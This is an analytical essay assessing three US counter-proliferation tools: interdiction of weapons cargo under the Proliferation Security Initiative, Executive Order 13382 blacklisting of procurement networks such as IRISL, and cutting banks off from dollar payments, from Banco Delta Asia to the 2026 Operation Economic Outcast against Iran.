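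The dispute is partly about what counts as a success. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* quotes an American official who said at a 2008 briefing that the initiative succeeds when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that standard the BBC China counts, but so does any seizure that governments would have made without the initiative. Wolf's account is more convincing. All four governments had endorsed the Statement a month earlier, but the intelligence work had started before that, and nothing in the operation depended on the Statement. The case is good evidence that diverting a ship to a friendly port works, but it does little to show that the initiative made the diversion possible.

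### Counting interdictions

In May 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited the initiative with 11 interdictions. Nikitin takes this to cover the previous nine months, while the Arms Control Association's assessment says it covers the two years since the initiative began. Joseph later reported "roughly two dozen" cases of cooperation between April 2005 and April 2006, and in July 2006 he spoke of more than 30 shipments. In 2008 he and a former White House official wrote of "dozens". The figures are roughly consistent, since 11 and two dozen make about 35, but the officials never published a list of the cases, so outsiders cannot check what they counted.

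Even an accurate count of interdictions would not show how much difference the initiative made. The United States was already working with other countries to stop shipments before 2003, and no public count exists of how many they stopped. A rise in interdictions could come from better intelligence or more smuggling. American officials have said that they do not know about every interdiction, because participants keep some secret from each other.

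The 2007 assessment compares the official claim of 30 interdictions in three years with a Stanford database that recorded an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year, and suggests that the result is poor. The comparison is weak because the official counts also include missile goods, while the database covers only nuclear trafficking. The number of weapons-related shipments that got through would be more useful, but nobody has that figure.

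More revealing than the totals are five cases that the US government described to foreign officials in May 2008, which Boese summarised.

| Date | Cargo | Destination | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers usable in a heavy-water reactor programme | Iran | A European government refused an export licence |
| November 2006 | Steel plates usable in missile parts | Iran | A third country stopped the plates and returned them |
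| February 2007 | American equipment usable for testing missile parts | Syria | Port authorities seized the equipment and returned it |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, an ingredient for rocket propellant | Iran | An Asian port state sent the diverted shipment back |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo from North Korea | Syria | A country refused to let the Syrian plane cross its airspace |

No navy boarded a ship in any of the five cases. The first was an ordinary refusal of an export licence, of the kind members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had been making for decades. Boese points out that four of the five transactions conflicted with national law or a Security Council resolution, so nobody can know whether the governments would have stopped them without the initiative. The United States often supplied the tip. In the first case, it told the European government what the company was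 about to ship, and that government investigated and refused the licence under its own export law.

By 2008 American officials were saying that the initiative should be judged by how well countries could carry out interdictions rather than by how many had taken place. Dunne agrees, but he criticises the training. The US Navy led three of the four live exercises in 2012, although most countries are far more likely to need a customs officer who knows which container to open. He prefers a tabletop exercise held in Dubai that year, in which officials worked through the seizure of a container in port.

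The Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* gives 107 endorsing states as of 2019, its latest figure, up from 11 at the start. This shows wide political support, but it is weak evidence of how many of these states would stop a ship when asked, since the Statement leaves that decision to each state.

### Objections and defences

China and India have questioned whether the interdictions are legal. The objection is weak if participants keep to the Statement, because they then use only powers they already have. The critics also feared that Washington wanted to go further than the Statement. John Bolton, one of the initiative's architects, argued that a right of pre-emptive self-defence could justify interdictions. Such a right would let a state search a foreign ship without the flag state's consent. The failed attempt to put boarding powers into Resolution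 1540 suggests their fear had some basis.

Critics also complain of double standards. The United States has aimed the initiative at Iran, North Korea and Syria but not at India or Pakistan, although both built covert networks to buy nuclear goods. Since there is no agreed list of targets, the state that provides the intelligence has a lot of influence over whose cargo gets stopped. That intelligence can be wrong. In 1993 the United States wrongly suspected a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, which gives other governments a reason to ask for more than an American assurance.

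Defenders of the initiative claim only that it improves interdiction. An American official told Arms Control Today that interdictions had gone on for a long time and that the initiative was "a better way of doing it". It seems plausible that officials who have met at exercises know whom to call, what the other country's law allows and what evidence it needs, and this could save hours when a ship is about to leave port. But states can cooperate without endorsing the Statement, and those that endorse it can still refuse to help. American officials have described China as helpful on interdictions, though it remains outside the initiative.

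### Seizures since 2025

In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a more forceful operation, in which American special forces boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, took cargo on its way from China to Iran, and let the ship continue. As relayed in TRT World's *US forces intercept ship, seize cargo destined for Iran from China*, the cargo consisted of dual-use components, and American intelligence believed the buyers were companies that procure parts for Iran's missile programme. The account comes from unnamed American officials, one of whom said the United States had destroyed the shipment. The military command responsible declined to comment, and China and Iran did not respond to the newspaper.

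Unlike the So San's cargo, this shipment did not reach its buyer, but the legal basis for the operation is unclear. The Journal could not establish the ship's name or owner, so outsiders cannot tell whether a flag state had agreed to the search. On the Western view of snapback, the UN arms restrictions on Iran had returned in late September, which might explain why the United States considered the cargo illicit. Those restrictions would not by themselves justify the boarding, because Resolution 1929, even if restored, requires the flag state's consent.

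Some endorsing states have also used the initiative to coordinate their policy on Iran. In October 2023, as UN limits on Iran's missile programme were about to expire, a group of them promised to keep working against missile-related shipments, in a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. On 2 October 2026 the United States and other participants pledged to share intelligence faster and step up interdictions of goods going to and from Iran, including goods for drones. They also called on all UN members to implement the six restored resolutions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*. Russia, long a member of the experts group, denies that those resolutions are in force, so the disagreement that divides the Security Council also affects the initiative.

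These efforts are separate from the naval war that began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States later blockaded Iranian ports, turning back scores of ships and firing on six that disobeyed, according to AFP's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean* (2026). A blockade is an act of war that closes a port or coast to shipping, whatever the cargo, whereas an interdiction under the Statement relies on peacetime law and targets a particular shipment that there is reason to suspect. The ships turned back from Iranian ports are therefore not evidence of how well the initiative works.

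American operations against oil tankers far from Iran are harder to classify. In April 2026, US forces seized the Tifani in the Indian Ocean, carrying about 1.9 million barrels of Iranian crude, according to NDTV's *How A Sanctioned "Floating Gas Station" Helped Iran Transfer Oil*. The Pentagon described this as maritime enforcement against sanctioned ships, although it took place during the war. Oil pays for weapons but is not a weapons good, so seizing it goes beyond the Initiative's Statement of Interdiction Principles.

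In June American forces boarded another tanker, the Davina. The US military called it a "sanctioned stateless vessel" and the operation a "right-of-visit boarding", the same ground that Spain had for stopping the So San. The US Treasury had put the Davina on its sanctions list in 2024 for carrying Iranian oil to China. *US forces board 'sanctioned vessel' in Indian Ocean* (Berker, 2026) reports that the military also said sanctioned parties could not use international waters "as a shield". The navy could board the Davina because the ship had no nationality. An American sanctions listing does not by itself give the US Navy a right to board a foreign ship.

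This gives shipping registries some influence over which ships can be stopped. If a registry removes a sanctioned ship and no other country registers it, the ship becomes stateless and any navy may board it. In July 2026 the United States and Antigua and Barbuda brought together registries and maritime authorities from 26 countries to discuss enforcing sanctions, according to SKN PULSE's *United States And Antigua And Barbuda Co-Host Global Maritime Security*.

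## US blacklisting of procurement networks under Executive Order 13382

The United States uses Executive Order 13382, which President George W. Bush signed on 28 June 2005, to blacklist companies and ships that help to spread nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles that carry them. The order's main targets are procurement networks, which are the front companies, brokers and shippers that a weapons programme uses to buy controlled goods abroad.

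### What the order says

The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law that lets the president block property and ban transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. An earlier order had declared one over weapons of mass destruction in November 1994, so Bush needed neither a new law nor a Security Council vote. The text, The White House's *Blocking Property of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferators and Their Supporters* (2005), gives four ways onto the list:

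- An annex named the first eight organisations: four in Iran, including its Atomic Energy Organization, three in North Korea and one in Syria.
- The Secretary of State can list foreign people or companies whose activities have "materially contributed" to the spread of such weapons, or risk doing so.
- The Treasury can list anyone who has given, or tried to give, "financial, material, technological or other support" to such activities or to a party already listed.
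- The Treasury can also list anyone whom a listed party owns or controls, or who acts on its behalf.

The third test, which lawyers often call "material support", also covers other kinds of support. The order sets no minimum value and does not require the supporter to have known what the goods were for. The support does not have to involve weapons either. Under the wording of the order, an insurer that covers a listed company's grain shipments meets the test because it has provided a service to a listed party.

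The order freezes any property of a listed party that is in the United States or held by an American person or company, including a company's foreign branches. Americans may not pay the listed party, supply it or accept anything from it. The government gives no warning, because the party could then move its money before the freeze.

### How one listing leads to the next

The support test also lets the order work as a secondary sanction. Suppose the Treasury lists a Hong Kong trading company that has been buying vacuum pumps for Iran. If a Malaysian manufacturer keeps selling to that company, the Treasury can list the manufacturer too, for supporting a listed party. The same applies to the shipping agent who books the cargo and the bank that handles the payment. Once listed, each of them exposes its own suppliers and customers to the same risk, and the order sets no limit on how far this can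 go.

Most foreign firms do more business with America than with the listed company, so many will stop dealing with that company before the Treasury acts against them. Banks have the most to lose, because a listing can cut them off from dollar payments. Foreign regulators also help publicize the listings. Malta's financial regulator, for example, posted an American notice about ten companies linked to Iran's shipping line (MFSA, *U.S. Designation of Ten Entities*, 2018), although the order does not bind Maltese banks.

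### Iran's shipping line

The State Department listed Iran's defence ministry in October 2007. On 10 September 2008 the Treasury listed the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL), the national cargo carrier, for transporting the ministry's goods, along with 18 IRISL affiliates. One affiliate, Irinvestship, was listed for its ties to IRISL, and another, IRISL (UK) Ltd, was listed because Irinvestship owned or controlled it.

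In *Major Iranian Shipping Company Designated for Proliferation Activity* (2008), the U.S. Treasury Department announced that it had blacklisted Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL). It said IRISL had carried a chemical for Iran's missile programme in 2007 and had hidden military cargo behind vague descriptions and cover companies. Two days later, Iran objected to "baseless allegations" and "illegal unilateral measures" in its UN mission's *Press Release on the Sanctioning of Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines* (2008). Security Council Resolution 1803, adopted that March, had only called on states to inspect IRISL cargoes in their ports when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The blacklisting also affected ordinary commerce, because IRISL carried nearly a third of Iran's imports and exports, according to a Reuters investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *Iran's Global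 Cat-And-Mouse Game on Sanctions*.

The Treasury published the names of 123 IRISL ships and the permanent number that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) gives each vessel. IRISL began renaming the ships and transferring them to shell companies. By March 2010 at least 80 had new names, according to Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project. Fourteen of the new owners shared an address in a Maltese apartment building with IRISL's local branch. The Treasury had promised to update its list within two weeks of learning of a change, but it had not added any of the new names. A bank that checked only the name of a renamed ship would therefore find no match, and the IMO number did not always appear on the cargo documents.

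By the time the American government warned about one freighter's name and shell company, the ship had already become the Amplify and had another new owner on paper, according to the New York Times investigation carried in the Star-Advertiser's *Web of shell companies veils trade by Iran's fleet*. A legal expert with IRISL told a reporter that blacklisting ships under new management was "a very time-consuming process", which gave the company time to register them elsewhere (PBS (2011)).

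The Treasury later put more effort into keeping up with IRISL. By March 2011 it had identified 156 ships and was adding the codes that identify a company's containers (OFAC (2011)). Later that year, new designations brought the number of listed companies and people linked to IRISL to 121, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Designates Ten Shipping Companies, Three Individuals*. The same day, the Manhattan district attorney charged 11 companies and five people with falsifying bank records to get IRISL's payments through New York. The payments totaled more than $60 million, and investigators said the banks had been deceived, according to a legal briefing, *New Actions Taken Against Iran Shipping Lines and Its Affiliates*.

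Reuters counted at least 878 changes to IRISL's fleet in the 40 months after the first listing, or about 22 a month. These included 157 name changes and 94 flag changes. Reuters also found that 130 of the 144 banned ships were still calling at major ports, according to Iran Times' *IRISL staying one step ahead of US enforcers*.

These figures alone make the listing look like a failure because they do not measure how the changes hurt IRISL. Iran Watch surveyed the fleet in July 2012 and found no blacklisted ship still flying the flag of Malta, once a favourite. Bolivia had accepted some of the ships and then removed them from its register, and others had moved to the registers of Moldova, Sierra Leone and Tanzania. One tanker, the Amin, was sailing after losing its flag. IRISL's joint venture with India's state shipping company had dissolved after three decades, and IRISL's ships no longer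 called at European ports.

This was not due to the American listing alone. The European Union also sanctioned IRISL, which challenged those sanctions in the EU's courts, and they probably mattered more in European ports. The survey is good evidence that the combined sanctions hurt the company, but much weaker evidence that they delayed Iran's nuclear programme, since a carrier can lose most of its European business and still deliver a few containers of parts.

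In 2020, after leaving the nuclear deal, the United States again sanctioned IRISL, Iran's national shipping line, under the order, along with a subsidiary in Shanghai. It had announced the move six months in advance so that exporters of humanitarian goods such as food and medicine could find other ships, according to a statement reproduced by USIP.

### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a Chinese broker whom the United States accuses of supplying Iran's ballistic missile programme. King's College London's *Wanted* (2014) recounts that the State Department penalised his company, LIMMT, in 2004, before the order existed. In 2006, according to *Time*, the United States banned him from dealing with American companies. New York prosecutors later indicted Li and LIMMT on 118 counts.

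Li stayed in business despite these measures. In April 2014 the United States announced a second, federal indictment, which accused him of moving millions of dollars through American banks in breach of sanctions. The government also blacklisted eight more companies, seized nearly $7 million that it attributed to his front companies, and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. King's College London found that Chinese company records suggested that the eight names belonged to only four firms. The U.S. Justice Department described Li as a fugitive, and neither indictment brought him before an American court.

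The lawyer behind Export Law Blog asked what a prosecution could add when the Treasury could already list Li's companies and the government could seize their money. It probably added little beyond the reward and a reason for Li not to travel. The seizure is more informative because it shows that the listings had not cut Li off. Ten years after the first penalty, he was still selling to Iran and being paid in dollars. But he had evidently not found a good substitute for the dollar, which is why the United States could take the $7 million without China's help.

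### What evaluators could measure

By June 2007, two years after Bush signed the order, the Treasury had listed 43 people and organisations under it. *U.S. Efforts to Combat Nuclear Networks Need Better Data on Proliferation Risks* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Treasury could not identify which parties on its sanctions list were there for nuclear reasons. The FBI gave GAO two conflicting sets of statistics on its open nuclear cases. Customs officials could search their records for words such as "nuclear", but had no category for seizures of dual-use goods.

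GAO also found that nobody publicly identified with the Khan network was on the Treasury's list, nearly four years after the network's exposure. The Treasury answered that several agencies choose the targets together and that it records the reason for each listing when it makes the listing. GAO pointed out that it had asked for a complete list of the nuclear cases but had not received one.

This shows only that the government could not tell whether the listings worked, not that they failed. GAO recommended marking nuclear cases in the databases, which would help officials count their actions but not measure how many pumps a weapons programme had gone without, or for how long. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which investigates illegal exports, told GAO that even classifying cases was hard, because investigators often do not know the real use of dual-use parts.

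### How networks re-form

More recent research follows individual networks through company records. Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* looks at the network of Emily Liu, a Chinese citizen. In July 2017, the Treasury listed her and three of her companies for buying Western electronics for an Iranian maker of radars and missile guidance systems. Two of the companies then dissolved. Innovia, a company started in Hong Kong in 2017, became part of the network, which added another company, Micro Device, in 2024. The Treasury did not list either one until October 2025.

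Hong Kong businesses known as company secretaries made this easier. They register companies for clients, file their annual paperwork and often lend them an address. The service is legal and mostly routine, but it lets a procurement network replace a company cheaply and give the new one a respectable-looking office address. One family of company secretaries, on a single floor of a Hong Kong office block, served Liu's network for about a decade.

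Caves and Lincy (2025), in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*, found the same pattern in other trading hubs, including Turkey, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Small traders, often with a single owner, close after a listing and reopen under a new name. Larger companies are more reluctant to risk sanctions. They also counted 164 non-Iranian entities that the United States had listed under the order by mid-October 2024, 84 of them connected to China or Hong Kong.

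### Listing the address

The US Commerce Department has tried to make new companies less useful to procurement networks by adding addresses to its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. It began doing this in 2024, at first to stop goods reaching Russia. An exporter now needs a licence to send controlled items to any company at a listed address, even a new company with no ownership link to a listed firm. More than 1,400 companies and other entities were located at the 16 addresses listed that year, according to figures from the research firm Kharon cited by the Wisconsin Project. In October 2025 the department added three addresses connected to Liu's network.

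Jinzhong, a company secretary, stopped serving Micro Device about a month after the Treasury listed that company. It had also left one of the three addresses in January 2025, nine months before the Commerce Department listed that address. Another company secretary, Tenyan, moved to a different building about a month after its address was listed. The Wisconsin Project wants officials to keep listing new addresses as these businesses move, since each address covers many companies. The policy will also catch honest firms that share an address, although they can apply for a licence.

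### Does listing delay a programme or only move the trade?

Caves and Lincy argue that even temporary disruption is useful when Iran is trying to rebuild its stocks of missiles and drones. Their best figures come from a related measure against Russia. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for certain military-usable goods. Turkish exports of these goods to Russia reportedly fell 40% in the first quarter of 2024, and shipments through Hong Kong fell 28% over a similar period. They accept that some of the effect wears off as buyers find other routes. They also wrote, before the 2025 strikes, that export restrictions could no longer stop Iran from producing enough material for a small nuclear arsenal.

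The critics' case is strongest where the listed party is easy to replace. C4ADS (2025), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, makes the same case about oil tankers, even though they cost far more than a shell company. It studied a fleet of 56 tankers that disguised the origin of their oil. The Treasury had listed 43 of them by May 2025, but nobody had publicly identified who ultimately controlled the fleet. Caves and Lincy are more hopeful about listing tankers, because the oil trade depends on a limited number of them, whereas ball bearings and transistors are small and pass through many distributors.

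The critics seem right about small trading companies. Liu's network kept buying for years after its first listing, and there is no good evidence that the interruption was long. The critics are less convincing about IRISL, which could rename its ships but could not easily replace its European ports or its Indian partner. A one-person trading company in Hong Kong loses little when the Treasury lists it, but the bank that handles its payments could lose its dollar business, so the bank has much more reason to ask what the money is for.

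## Exclusion from dollar banking, from Banco Delta Asia to Iran

A bank that handles a front company's payment for vacuum pumps earns a small fee but risks its whole dollar business. The United States has exploited that imbalance since 2005, first against one bank in Macau and later against banks in any country that deal with Iran.

### One payment through New York

Suppose the front company is in Hong Kong and owes $200,000 to a pump manufacturer in Malaysia. They have agreed a price in dollars, but neither company's bank can settle a dollar payment on its own. Each therefore keeps a correspondent account in New York, which is an account that one bank holds at another so that it can make payments in that bank's currency. The payment takes four steps:

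1. The Hong Kong bank deducts $200,000 from the company's account and sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York. It usually does this over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks but holds no money.
2. The New York bank deducts the sum from the Hong Kong bank's correspondent account.
3. It pays the Malaysian bank's correspondent, also in New York, through an American clearing system.
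4. The second New York bank credits the Malaysian bank, which credits the manufacturer.

The pumps never enter the United States, and neither the buyer nor the seller is American. But two American banks handle the payment, and American sanctions require them to stop it if a listed party has an interest in the money.

American law also forbids foreign banks to cause an American bank to break sanctions, even if the American bank doesn't know it is doing so, as the U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* explains. A Hong Kong bank can therefore break American law by removing an Iranian customer's name from a payment instruction, even if it acts only in Hong Kong. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to hiding payments for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban customers in this way, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

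A bank can avoid this liability by keeping the payment out of New York, for instance by settling in Chinese yuan. The other American threat is harder to avoid. The United States can close the bank's correspondent accounts, which would leave it unable to make dollar payments for any of its customers.

### Banco Delta Asia

Section 311 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, lets the Treasury find that a foreign bank is "of primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then make American banks keep extra records on that bank or, in the most severe case, close its correspondent accounts. These measures do not freeze anyone's money, and the Treasury can impose them without a conviction or a Security Council vote.

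On 15 September 2005 the Treasury made such a finding against Banco Delta Asia, a small family-controlled bank in Macau. Macau is a Chinese territory with its own bank regulator. The Treasury accused the bank of taking counterfeit dollars from North Korean customers and laundering the proceeds of smuggling. It proposed a rule to close the bank's American accounts. The bank denied knowingly doing anything illegal.

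A proposed rule has no legal force, but customers withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government sent in its own administrators to keep the bank open, and they froze about 50 accounts with North Korean connections, which held roughly $25 million. Macau froze the money, although people often attribute the freeze to the United States.

The sum was small even for North Korea, and the reaction of other banks did more harm. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge of the policy, said in 2006 that about two dozen financial institutions had reduced or ended their North Korean business. No American order required them to, but their managers had seen a proposal nearly bring down a bank, and North Korean customers were worth little to them.

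The timing was awkward for American diplomats because, four days after the finding, North Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. After one more meeting that November, it stayed away from the talks for over a year and demanded its money back. It tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device on 9 October. North Korea might well have tested anyway, since it had declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. But the dispute over the bank delayed negotiations for a year and gave North Korea a grievance to cite.

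Returning the money was harder than freezing it. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, and the United States promised to settle the bank dispute within 30 days. In March the Treasury made its rule against the bank final but let Macau release the money, which was supposed to go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing. The Bank of China refused to take it. American officials assured banks that they would not be punished for handling the money, but for three months none would accept it from a bank that the Treasury had just formally cut off. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York itself transferred the money to Russia's central bank, which forwarded it to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East. North Korea shut the reactor down in July. Banco Delta Asia remained cut off until the Treasury repealed the rule in 2020.

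The case is good evidence that the measure is powerful, but it does little to show that the measure is useful in bargaining. A government trading sanctions relief for concessions has to be able to deliver the relief, and here that depended on private banks that had no reason to take the risk.

### Iran and the general threat

Section 311 requires a separate finding for each bank. In July 2010 Congress passed CISADA, which turned the threat into a standing rule for Iran. The law required the Treasury to close or restrict the American accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly handled a significant transaction for a listed Iranian bank or for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel army. At the end of 2011 Congress extended the threat to banks dealing with Iran's central bank, which received the payments for Iranian oil, but exempted banks in countries that significantly cut their purchases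 of that oil.

With these secondary sanctions in force, Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over one million in 2013, though the European Union's oil embargo caused part of the fall.

The Treasury seldom had to carry out the threat. In July 2012 it cut off Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. Kunlun, which belonged to a Chinese state oil company and did little business in dollars, went on handling Iranian payments for years and became the main Chinese bank for them.

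### The bank's choice

A simple inequality explains why Kunlun kept its Iranian customers while most banks dropped theirs. Let *p* be the probability that the United States penalises the bank, *L* what the bank would lose without dollar access, and *π* its profit from the trade. The bank complies when

*p* × *L* > *π*

The numbers below are invented to show how the choice varies.

| Bank and business | Profit (*π*) | Loss if cut off (*L*) | Chance of penalty (*p*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Choice |
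|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International bank, Iranian oil | $5 million | $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | Refuses |
| Small bank with few dollar customers, Iranian oil | $5 million | $4 million | 50% | $2 million | Accepts |
| Giant bank that Washington fears to cut off, Iranian oil | $5 million | $50 billion | 0.005% | $2.5 million | Accepts |
| International bank, medicine for Iran | $50,000 | $2 billion | 0.01% | $200,000 | Refuses |

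The international bank would give up the oil business if the probability of the penalty were anything above 0.25%, so the Treasury can influence it with a few well-publicised cases. Such cases would not deter the small bank, which would profit even if the penalty were certain. The giant bank has the most to lose, but cutting it off would also hurt American companies and perhaps the world economy, so its managers may reasonably doubt that the Treasury would do it. The bank in the last row refuses a legal trade because the profit is too small to justify even a slight risk of a mistake.

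Real banks don't know *p*, and the Treasury can raise their estimate of it just by issuing a warning. The inequality also assumes that the bank knows who its customer is, and front companies exist to hide that. And it leaves out the bank's own government, which may want the trade to continue.

### Acting against the allies in 2018

In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal, and American secondary sanctions returned in August and November. The European Union opposed this and updated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. A bank that complied could be fined, but European governments were unlikely to impose a fine anywhere near the value of its dollar business.

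The French oil company Total had spent less than €40 million on a gas project in Iran when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. Total left the project, saying that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. Other large European companies, including Maersk and Siemens, wound down their business in Iran.

SWIFT faced the same choice. It had disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it to, but no European law required it to do so in 2018. American officials warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving listed Iranian banks. In November it suspended some of them, calling the step regrettable and citing the stability of the financial system. Because SWIFT carries payment messages for every major currency, the suspension also made it harder for those banks to do business in euros.

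France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried to get around the problem with INSTEX, a company they set up in Paris in January 2019. They meant it to allow trade with Iran without money crossing the country's border. If a German firm sold medical equipment to an Iranian hospital and a French firm bought Iranian pistachios, INSTEX would have the French importer pay the German exporter. In Iran, a matching company would have the hospital pay the pistachio grower.

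INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners decided to close it in 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing it, and Iran may have done so, but the design was also weak. INSTEX needed European imports from Iran to balance the exports, and Europe bought little from Iran apart from oil, which INSTEX did not handle. It also did not protect the companies using it, because an exporter could still lose its American customers however the payment was routed.

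### The oil that China kept buying

Iran's oil exports fell to a few hundred thousand barrels a day after the United States ended its last sanctions exemptions for buyers in 2019. By 2024 they had recovered to around 1.5 million, and nearly all of it went to China. The main buyers are small independent refineries known as teapots, according to FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025). Like the small bank in the table, they have little use for dollar accounts, because they sell mostly within China. One of them, Shandong Shengxing Chemical, paid more than $800 million to an Iranian front company between March 2020 and January 2023.

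A lot of Iran's money still passes through New York. American banks report suspicious payments to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. In the reports for 2024, FinCEN found about $9 billion potentially linked to Iranian "shadow banking", its term for the exchange houses, front companies and banks that Iran uses to move money despite the sanctions.

In the typical route FinCEN describes, an oil buyer in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates pays a company that Iran secretly controls, often a shell company in Hong Kong. That company sends the money through American correspondent accounts to another shell company, usually in Dubai. The money can then pay for shipping, investments or equipment. Just 166 companies conducted 95% of the activity.

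Only about $413 million, or 5%, involved companies that may have been buying export-controlled technology. This part of the trade is the closest to the weapons programmes, and a bank is unlikely to spot it by its size. One Hong Kong shell company sent about $60 million to eight such companies in Oman and Qatar in five months.

The $9 billion is a rough guide to the scale. FinCEN counted only payments of $500,000 or more that somebody reported, so it missed any that banks didn't notice. It also warns that such reports can include attempted payments and legal business. But the figure shows that sanctions have not driven Iran out of the dollar system. Presumably many of its suppliers and shipowners still want dollars, and its shell companies can still find banks that will send them.

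### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States and Iran were at war from February 2026. In June they agreed to a memorandum that offered possible sanctions relief. The memorandum lapsed in August, a week before the Treasury began its next campaign, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

The Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August. It opened five more sectors of Iran's economy to secondary sanctions: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. It can now sanction a foreigner for working in one of these sectors without showing a connection to weapons. The same day, it sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and said it would give every country a deadline to shut down the Iranian business that American officials had identified there, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian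 Regime on Economic D-Day*.

Four days later the Treasury returned to section 311 and proposed closing the American correspondent accounts of the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. It said the branches had processed about $1.8 billion for 103 suspected front companies between January 2024 and June 2026. About $520 million of this came in the last 12 months, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). That is about $43 million a month, down from about $71 million a month over the previous year and a half, so the suspicious business was already shrinking when the Treasury acted.

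The proposal would bar American banks from holding accounts for the branches. It would also require them to take reasonable steps to reject payments involving the branches that arrived through other foreign banks, and to check their foreign correspondent banks for such payments. Without the last two requirements, the branches could still reach the dollar system through another foreign bank's account at an American bank.

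The Treasury exempted Banque Misr's operations outside the Emirates. This limits the damage to Egypt's banking system but weakens the threat, since the bank would lose only its Emirati dollar business. The public comment period ended on 1 October, and the cut-off had still not taken effect in late November, according to L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all'Iran*. Other banks may act before the rule is final, as they did with Banco Delta Asia in 2005.

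The Treasury has also gone after banks directly. It listed a Turkish investment bank, and on 5 October it warned foreign banks that it could target them at any time, without notice, for dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions*. In the inequality, the warning raises *p* for every bank at once and takes the Treasury almost no effort.

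Europe has been more supportive than in 2018, though less than Washington claimed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 4 September that the EU had "officially joined" the operation, according to Euronews' *US claims EU joined new Iran sanctions push* (2026). The EU's statement of 31 August welcomes additional economic pressure on Iran, "including through the US led Operation Economic Outcast", but commits the EU to no new measure (EEAS, *Statement in context of G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors meetings*, 2026). The United Kingdom, however, began on 23 September to refuse, as a rule, licence applications from sanctioned Iranian banks operating in Britain, according to The Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026).

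On 23 November the Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, alleged front companies and individuals. At least eight of the companies were in Dubai, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions alleged Iran ‘shadow-banking’ networks*. The same day, FinCEN published a new estimate of $14.7 billion in suspected shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026. Chinese banks sent the most money into the Emirates, about $2.6 billion, according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people*. Banks in Singapore sent $981 million and British banks $922 million. British banks have a great deal to lose in New York, so most of them were probably deceived about their customers.

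The new total covers 20 months and averages about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024, when the total was $9 billion. Trump restored his "maximum pressure" policy in February 2025, and these figures give no sign that it reduced the flow. They are weak evidence either way, because banks report more when they are more alert. They also can't be used to judge whether Economic Outcast is working, because the reports behind them predate it.

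Bessent says that Iran's economy is "underwater". That may be true, but Iran is also under naval blockade and has been bombed, and nobody has separated the effect of the banking measures from the effects of the blockade and the bombing. The measures had produced no political result by the beginning of December. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that Iran was refusing to negotiate until the United States met seven conditions, including an end to the sanctions. American officials were considering more strikes.

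### Medicine and family money

American sanctions on Iran exempt food and medicine. Human Rights Watch argued in *Maximum Pressure* (2019) that the exemptions often failed because banks and suppliers would not take the risk. Its examples included Iranians with epidermolysis bullosa, a rare disease that makes the skin blister and tear. A Swedish company that made special dressings for the disease had stopped supplying Iran, citing the sanctions.

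The American government answers that Iran's leaders are to blame. When it announced the November 2026 sanctions, the State Department said the regime funded terrorism abroad "while the Iranian people pay the price at home", as JNS reports. The Treasury has also cited whistleblowers who say Iranian officials embezzled billions of dollars through the shadow banks. In 2020 the United States backed a Swiss payment channel for food and medicine, which began with about $2.5 million of cancer and transplant drugs.

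Iran's spending choices do not explain why a bank would refuse a payment for medicine when the buyer has the money, although the government could spend more on hospitals. Setting up the Swiss channel was an admission that the exemptions were not enough. The evidence is stronger for refused payments than for deaths or illness, because Iran's health system also suffered from the collapse of the currency, the pandemic and bad management.

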